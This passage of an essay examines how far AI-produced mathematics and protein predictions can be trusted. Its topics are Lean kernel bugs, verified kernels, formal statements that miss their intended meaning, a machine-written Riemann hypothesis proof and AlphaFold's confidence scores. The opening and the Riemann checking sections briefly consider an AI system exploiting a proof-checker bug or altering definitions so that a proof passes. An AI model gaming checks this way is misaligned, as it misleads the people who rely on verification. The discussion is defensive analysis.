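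An honest author's mistake is unlikely to get past two programs with different faults, but a system that keeps trying until both accept its output could find an error that does, if one exists. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs. A week before the Collatz flaw came to light, Lean's developers had repaired another flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a separate release note (Lean 2026). Unlike the Collatz flaw, it did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

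### Kernels with their own consistency proofs

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, thought the real remedy was a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. He first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but this was too slow. He then supervised Anthropic's model Claude as it wrote con-leche, the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, so the kernel cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

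This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz episode. It also does little to slow checking, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) warns that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program may still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

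The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so a flaw in the kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. But a bad proof would have passed only if it triggered the flaw, and people can recheck the proof with other kernels.

Since October 2026, Lean has included a single command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others. The following month, the community used con-leche to check the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But one project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments that large.

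### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

People still have to check that a formal statement in Lean matches the intended one, no matter how reliable Lean's kernel is. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask when someone claims that a proof has been checked in Lean, especially if an AI wrote the code.

A Lean statement may not match the informal one it is meant to express. Buzzard's example is a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version must require a, b and c to be positive.

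This mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false statement. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is worse. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberate example. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis required the sum of the primes minus the even number to be zero, rather than requiring the two to be equal. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, and a seventh would have too, because the statement Karazoupis had written is true.

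Such mismatches also arise by accident. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, March 2026) reported a test of Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a proof that compiled for 97.6 per cent of them, but only 67.3 per cent of the formal statements matched the meaning of the problem, so counting compiled proofs would have missed almost all of the failures.

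Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a short statement with the original in minutes, as with the Kepler conjecture. But some statements depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, with about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries in the classification.

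Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The classification lists every finite simple group, so if somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the statement would normally be false. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because an entry that let in extra groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

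Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on his own computer, inside a sandbox in case the code did something destructive, but quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. In principle anyone can rerun a formal proof, but most mathematicians would have to borrow a computer to check one this large, as Buzzard did from the company whose work he was checking.

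The last two questions, whose wording Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces, are more technical.

Lean lets authors leave a step unproved by writing "sorry", and it lets them add axioms. Either could make a proof worthless. Lean's Comparator tool checks that the finished proof establishes exactly the statement given in a separate file. The example in Lean's documentation permits only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

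**Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** Kumar's did. The usual precaution is to run up-to-date copies of several kernels.

The Palomar registry, which opened in August 2026, carries out some of these checks for readers who don't know Lean. Terence Tao, who is on its scientific advisory board, explains in *Palomar* (2026) that authors submit a short "challenge file" stating their results, a proof of any length, and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the challenge file, and a large language model then judges whether the description matches. Tao stresses that the registry is not a peer-reviewed journal and recommends that a person also review each submission. Human review is useful because no kernel can test whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, and a language model may misread a definition in the same way as the model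 that wrote it.

### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an internal AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups. The model spent an average of three hours on each result.

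OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In his Xena Project post, Buzzard traces the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers came with Lean code. We would expect this if formal checking catches sign errors, but three papers are too few to show much, and one day is too short to find every mistake in the rest.

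Lean code accompanied 290 of the results, but in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result, and he points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything. He guesses that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. Still, a reader who assumed from the Lean code that Lean had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about those 38. For many of the others, nobody had yet worked through the four questions, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

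Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, was troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". A mathematician normally comes to know a theorem by trying to refute it and finding out why the attempt fails, and a certificate is a poor substitute for that. The comparison with authority goes a little too far, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, whereas Hardwig's layperson could never examine the expert's reasons. But Friedman is right that rerunning the check doesn't show a person why the theorem is true.

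### What a verified translation leaves unchecked

Even if the formal statement is right and every kernel accepts the proof, the accompanying paper could still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore verified the theorem, but not the proof they supplied.

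This is a natural result of how AI systems formalise proofs. A system starts from the written argument and revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. The kernel doesn't check whether the Lean version matches the text, and if the text is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and his colleagues found similar departures in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow under an external force can "blow up", meaning the solution breaks down after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result uses m + 5, so it is weaker and does not establish the lemma as stated in the paper. The Lean version of a bound on the effect of pressure also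 contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and its proof uses a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that readers cannot count the Lean proof as a review of the paper. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch over derivatives does not suggest an error in the written proof either, because the paper gives its own short argument for m + 4. Gonthier and Hales had left a similar gap between the formal and original proofs when they formalised rewritten versions, but their readers knew that the proofs had changed.

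Whether the gap matters depends on what someone wants to adopt. A researcher who only needs to know that blow-up occurs can rely on the formal theorem, after checking its statement. Someone who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to read the paper's argument or ask for a formal proof of that lemma.

Bastounis and his colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can guarantee to resolve the ambiguities in every text. People can still compare a particular lemma with its translation. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the two passages, it found each one in just over three minutes, though confirming them by hand was slow.

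Formalisation can test a written proof if the person formalising it tries to follow the text. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) worked without language models and found many errors and omissions in the published argument, all of which the formal version corrects. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method for holding machines to a similar standard, using proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. The method splits each written proof into segments before translating it, so that a reader can match each step of the text with a step in the code.

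## The machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with Claude. There was no written proof, so nobody had to ask whether the Lean code matched one. By the next afternoon the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library had certified the theorem as proved, although nobody, including Alpöge, understood the whole argument.

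### The hypothesis and the primes

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had discovered that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime. The factor for 2 is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, and the factor for 3 is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. Multiplying these two gives exactly one term for every number that is a product of 2s and 3s, as Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying the factors for all the primes gives back the original sum. Mathematicians can therefore learn about the primes by studying ζ.

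Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of these other points have a real part of ½.

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. Each zero of the zeta function adds an oscillation to this difference, and a zero with real part b adds one that grows roughly like xᵇ. Zeros off the line at real part ½ would come in pairs mirrored across it, so one zero in each pair would add an oscillation that eventually outgrows √x. If there are no such zeros, the difference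 stays below (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x above 2,657. At x = 1,000,000, that limit is about 550.

### What Alpöge released

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was more credible than most, and he offered something anyone could test. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude. Alpöge says he chose the general approach and Claude worked out much of the later argument, which uses parts of number theory he has not mastered. *Quanta Magazine*, cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

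In a four-page note accompanying the code, Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which is still more than any journal could have refereed.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. On this view, a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now it can exist without that understanding. Conrad's objection would be strong against a conventional paper, because referees rely on the author to answer questions and repair gaps.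 Here, programs could check every step without Alpöge's help. His announcement left the explanation for later, but he has promised to write a proper account.

### The first day of checking

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the code on the day it came out. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists each check with the time it finished. By 16:43 UTC, all 175,187 files in the proof had compiled without errors. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as a single object, and the third is the axiom of choice. If Claude had left a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in any step these theorems depend on, it would have appeared in the list of axioms.

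Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files that the proof uses with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. This ruled out the simple cheat of altering the library's definition of the zeta function to make the hypothesis easy to prove.

He then exported the finished proof, a file of more than 60 gigabytes, for other kernels to read. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes and con-leche after a little over three. A third kernel, lean4lean, worked through the compiled modules one at a time. It gave up on five of them when it reached its default limit on the number of steps, and passed all five once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict, because they did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses. When Sutherland last updated the page that evening, two runs were still going, including one of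 the official kernel on the exported file. (The official kernel had already rechecked every module separately.)

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification at 13:55 the next day, expressing "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Two separate tools had found that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in a short file that imports only Mathlib. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the export. Because the export is inert data, malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have interfered with the checkers. The communities concluded that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests.

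Anthropic's model, Claude, helped check the proof as well as produce it. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who started again from Alpöge's original archive and finished on 21 November, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had also written con-leche. A common-cause error would have been a reasonable worry if these had been the only checks, but people wrote nanoda and the official kernel. Sutherland also published his logs and the export, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test without using Claude.

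### What the checks established

The checks established that Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Since n can be zero, the points excluded by the second condition are the trivial zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the theorem excludes that point.

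That sentence also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the library's theory of the zeta function and its formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. That work would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the definitions. The statement was therefore more trustworthy than most of those that accompany machine-written proofs, where the same system often writes both the statement and the proof.

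Alpöge's code proves four theorems besides the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five, but the communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. The most important of the other four extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply the terms of the zeta function by a repeating pattern of coefficients, as in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. These functions describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders when divided by a given number. People call this extension the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but they also use that name for broader conjectures about other functions, which the code does not prove.

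A researcher who wants to use a theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis has to check which version it assumes. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …" (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and those now hold unconditionally. Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers depends on the extension to Dirichlet L-functions, which the proof also covers, so it too is now correct without any assumption. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Emil Artin's conjecture about remainders is still conditional, because it assumes a broader version that the proof does not cover.

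The checks also do not show that every intermediate result in the code means what its name suggests. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post sceptical of the AI proof, mentions critics who found vacuous definitions (conditions that everything or nothing satisfies) partway through. Even if they are right, the theorem stands, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernels checked every step that leads to it. As with the lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the problem would matter mainly to someone reusing an intermediate result.

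### Turning the code into an explanation

Nobody can yet explain why the theorem is true. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), published on the day of the release, ranks three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" and puts this one last. The first, about the equations of an ideal fluid, came with a proof that people can read.

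Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original and roughly a seventh of what Hales's team needed for the Kepler conjecture. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, including con-ron, and all of them accepted it. Because it rewrites Alpöge's proof, it adds little to the already strong evidence that the theorem is true. But it makes the argument much easier to study, and it suggests that most of the 17 million lines were not essential.

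Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other companies' models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and covers only the original hypothesis. It derives that hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The upper limit is the hard part, and the guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright. A number theorist who read the guide that week could therefore follow the last stage of the argument but had to rely on Lean for most of what comes before it.

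Hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Some, including De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the code should not be called a proof until people understand it.

### The competing human proof

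A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's, had written the 940-page draft without AI. Vakil explained in *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026) that Conrad had been studying it for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and to show it to more experts before announcing anything.

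Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Such reports are not conclusive. Persiflage, who doubted the proof for other reasons, gave them little weight because ChatGPT often makes serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 25 November Masullo himself was describing the manuscript as far from ready, with a number of problems. The manuscript remains an unfinished draft that nobody has confirmed.

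After months of work, an expert still could not say whether a text written for human readers was correct. Programs had settled that question within a day for a far longer text that no human could read. If Masullo's approach works, it may still be the easier one to learn from.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's standard

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers prizes of $1 million each. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It did not question the verification, but it expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained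 that their principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the current rules, which its board approved in 2018. The institute may award a prize only if four conditions hold:

- A qualifying outlet has published the solution. This normally means a refereed journal of worldwide repute.
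- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world have generally accepted the solution.
- The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

If the institute thinks a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, and decides based on their report. It keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years unless its board and scientific advisers agree otherwise.

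The two-year waiting period had not begun by 4 December because there was no paper to publish. Even if a journal had printed one that day, the institute could not have awarded the prize before December 2028. The institute could relax its requirements for the outlet if experts advised that a published solution was probably correct, which might make a formal proof eligible, but the two-year wait would still apply. The institute awarded its only Millennium Prize to date in 2010, to Grigori Perelman, who declined it. He had posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002.

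The rules don't mention understanding. To judge general acceptance, the institute may consider how many articles, books and conferences discuss a solution, how good they are, and what awards the solution has won. These are signs that mathematicians have absorbed a result, but a result can receive this attention without anyone understanding it in full, as the four-colour theorem did. The demand for "rigorous human understanding" is therefore the institute's interpretation, and it goes further than the text of the rules. The institute is entitled to make it because the rules give it sole discretion over what they mean.

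The Lean communities and the Clay Institute adopted the same result for different purposes. The communities wanted to know whether the theorem is true so that people can build on it, and the kernels and a correct statement were enough to establish that. They could also withdraw the certificate if someone found a flaw. The institute has to decide whether to reward an achievement and whom to credit. Its rules let it reconsider a refusal if new information emerges but contain no procedure for taking back a prize, so it has good reason to be slower.

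The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting period is a weaker reason to delay acceptance than it used to be. Two years of scrutiny is a sensible way to look for errors in a written proof, and the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof could have used more time. But once several kernels have accepted a formal proof, two more years are unlikely to reveal that the theorem is false. They would give mathematicians time to work out which ideas are new and where they came from. The institute needs to know this because its rules direct it to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights.

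The rules allow the institute to award the prize to one person or several, or to no one if it cannot settle the attribution. They give no guidance on a proof in which a machine supplied many of the decisive steps. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said of the prize, "We haven't decided."

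## AlphaFold's protein structures

Confirming a predicted protein structure, unlike checking a formal proof, requires laboratory work that can take years. Biologists nevertheless began to rely on AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, soon after it won a blind test in 2020. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions, and experimenters have examined only a tiny fraction of those proteins.

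### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, often several hundred long. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape costs more than reading its sequence of residues. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the system, biologists knew billions of sequences but had experimentally determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. The prediction problem is to compute the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

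One way to predict a protein's shape is to simulate the forces between its atoms, but this takes too much computing even for a protein of moderate size. Another is to compare related proteins from different species, which have different sequences but nearly the same shape. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and attracts residue 75, which is negative. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein unless another mutation reverses the other, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. This suggests that the residues touch in the folded protein, even though they are 55 places apart in the chain. Biologists had this idea by the 1990s, but residues can also change together without touching. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) dates the improvement in these predictions to about 2010, when new methods began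 to analyse all the pairs at once.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for relatives of the protein. It lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. A second table has an entry for every pair of residues, which describes how the two are placed relative to each other. A stack of 48 processing blocks then updates both tables, using each to revise the other. Some geometry is part of the design. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart, so the network revises each pair by looking at the other two sides of such triangles. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

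The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece, starts all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The whole network then runs again several times, with its own output as an extra input.

DeepMind's researchers designed these steps, but the numbers inside the network came from training. They trained it on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures, and on an earlier version's more confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. Jumper and colleagues could watch a structure form as the blocks ran. For one protein the right shape appeared early, while for another the predicted shape changed several times and settled only near the end. These intermediate structures show when the network arrives at a shape, but they don't give a biochemist a chain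 of reasons to check.

### The blind test

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set it up because they suspected that some reported successes were "postdictions" of structures the predictors already knew. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet released or, in some cases, worked out. Teams receive only the sequences and have about three weeks to predict the structures. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

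The main measure of accuracy is the global distance test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and compare the positions of one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, in each residue. They calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions, then average the four percentages. If the figures are 70, 90, 98 and 100 per cent, for example, the score is 89.5. A score of about 20 means a largely random model, and one of about 50 means that the overall shape is right.

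In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives its median on the hardest targets as 87.0, where the best methods had reached only about 60 two years earlier. AlphaFold's typical backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team. Whether this counts as experimental accuracy depends on the threshold used. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, set it at a score of 95. The organisers set it at 90 in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), and about two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions passed that mark.

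The results were so good that they aroused suspicion. In August 2020, when the assessors knew AlphaFold only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas's team proposed a test using a receptor protein whose structure nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked the answer. The team had been unable to work out the structure despite having X-ray data for almost a decade. X-ray detectors record the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase (how its peaks line up with those of other waves), and crystallographers need both. They can estimate the phases from a model that is already close to the true structure. Group 427's model was close enough for the team to solve the structure readily.

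By the end of the CASP conference that December, Moult described the problem as solved for single protein chains. DeepMind had not yet published the method when Lupas and colleagues wrote their review, so they described the network from a conference talk and the opinions of other experts. They also considered the objection that a solution ought to bring understanding, and dismissed it as a matter of semantics.

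A fuller account of the network could not have replaced the blind test, because the same description of tables and triangles would fit a network that had memorised the PDB and failed on everything else. The test could detect that failure, and DeepMind had no control over which proteins were in it. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (2025) likewise attributes the wide adoption of AlphaFold 2 first to tests such as CASP and then to many later studies with experimental validation. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann uses the case as a counterexample to the view that relying on an opaque system requires trust in someone who understands it.

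The test covered only 87 protein domains, the compact units into which longer chains fold. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) notes that CASP targets like these are usually harder to predict than a newly solved structure picked at random. Jumper and colleagues also tried the network on 3,144 chains whose structures experimenters had released after its training data ended, and found a median backbone error of 1.46 Å. But a biologist can't tell from a good median whether the prediction for a particular protein is a bad one.

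### Two confidence scores

AlphaFold reports an estimated accuracy for each part of a prediction. One score, pLDDT, rates each residue from 0 to 100 by estimating how well the predicted distances between it and its neighbours match the real ones. Users treat values above 90 as very high confidence and values below 70 as low.

Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 chains. The best-fitting line was

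actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had an actual score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounts for a little under 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy (0.76² ≈ 0.58). It is close to right on average, but individual predictions can be a good deal better or worse than it suggests.

The second score, predicted aligned error, applies to pairs of residues. For residues i and j, it is the network's estimate of how far i would be from its true position if the predicted structure were laid over the real one so that j matched exactly.

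Suppose a protein has two domains, A and B, joined by a flexible linker. Both have a pLDDT of 93. The predicted aligned error is about 2 Å between residues in the same domain, but 25 Å between a residue in A and one in B. In the real protein, B is rotated by 40° about the linker compared with the prediction. A residue in B that lies 30 Å from the hinge is then

2 × 30 × sin 20° ≈ 20.5 Å

from where the prediction puts it. The distances within B have not changed, so its pLDDT of 93 can still be right.

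A picture of this prediction may show a groove between the domains. A chemist who designed a drug to fit the groove would be relying on an arrangement that is unreliable according to the second score. The chemist could reasonably target a pocket entirely within domain B.

Some proteins have no single correct arrangement of their parts to predict. In the 2024 round of CASP, assessors divided some chains into smaller units for scoring. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but two of the joins between these units were probably flexible, so the arrangement may depend on the protein's surroundings. Teams in that round also tried to predict the range of positions that a six-residue linker allows between two domains of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both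 kinds of experimental data used to assess them.

### Comparing predictions with experimental maps

X-ray crystallography produces a map of the electrons in a crystal, and crystallographers build a model of the atoms to fit it. CASP compares predictions with these models. But crystallographers may guess wrong where a map is blurred, and some researchers argued that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the models in the PDB. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing predictions directly with the maps.

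The model that a crystallographer uses to estimate phases can bias the map. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recalculated 102 maps from the original X-ray data without using the PDB models. They started from AlphaFold predictions, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the PDB models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

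Part of the difference came from predictions that were slightly bent or had a domain in the wrong place. When the researchers adjusted the predictions to remove these distortions, the correlation rose to 0.67. In the parts predicted with higher confidence, distances were typically wrong by 0.1 Å between nearby atoms and by 0.7 Å between atoms about 50 Å apart.

They also measured how far each alpha carbon was from its position in the PDB model. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in two crystal forms. These structures differ slightly because proteins are flexible.

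| | Median difference | Share differing by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

One in ten of the residues with very high confidence was therefore wrong by more than the width of an atom. pLDDT may still be well calibrated, because it estimates local accuracy, whereas this comparison overlays whole chains and so counts a correctly folded domain in the wrong place as an error. But someone who takes a pLDDT above 90 to mean that an atom's position is correct will be wrong fairly often.

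Side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the backbone, carry out much of a protein's chemistry. To judge them separately, Terwilliger and colleagues attached the predicted side chains to the experimental backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 per cent of the side chains had a different position from the PDB model, and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the map. Between crystal forms, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Of the 733 residues that the original publications had singled out for discussion, 53 were incompatible with the maps, also 7 per cent. DeepMind's tests had suggested similar error rates for side chains.

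How much these errors matter depends on the use. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, can usually ignore an error of 1 Å. A chemist studying how a drug fits into a pocket may not be able to. Suppose ten residues line the pocket, all with a pLDDT above 90. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of a large error, the chance that all ten were free of large errors would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Errors tend to cluster, so the real chance is probably higher, but the chemist would still want to check the pocket by experiment.

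The proteins in this study were also easier to predict than most. AlphaFold assigned very high confidence to 86 per cent of their residues, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm the details by experiment, especially where a protein interacts with something the prediction leaves out.

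### Where newer systems fail

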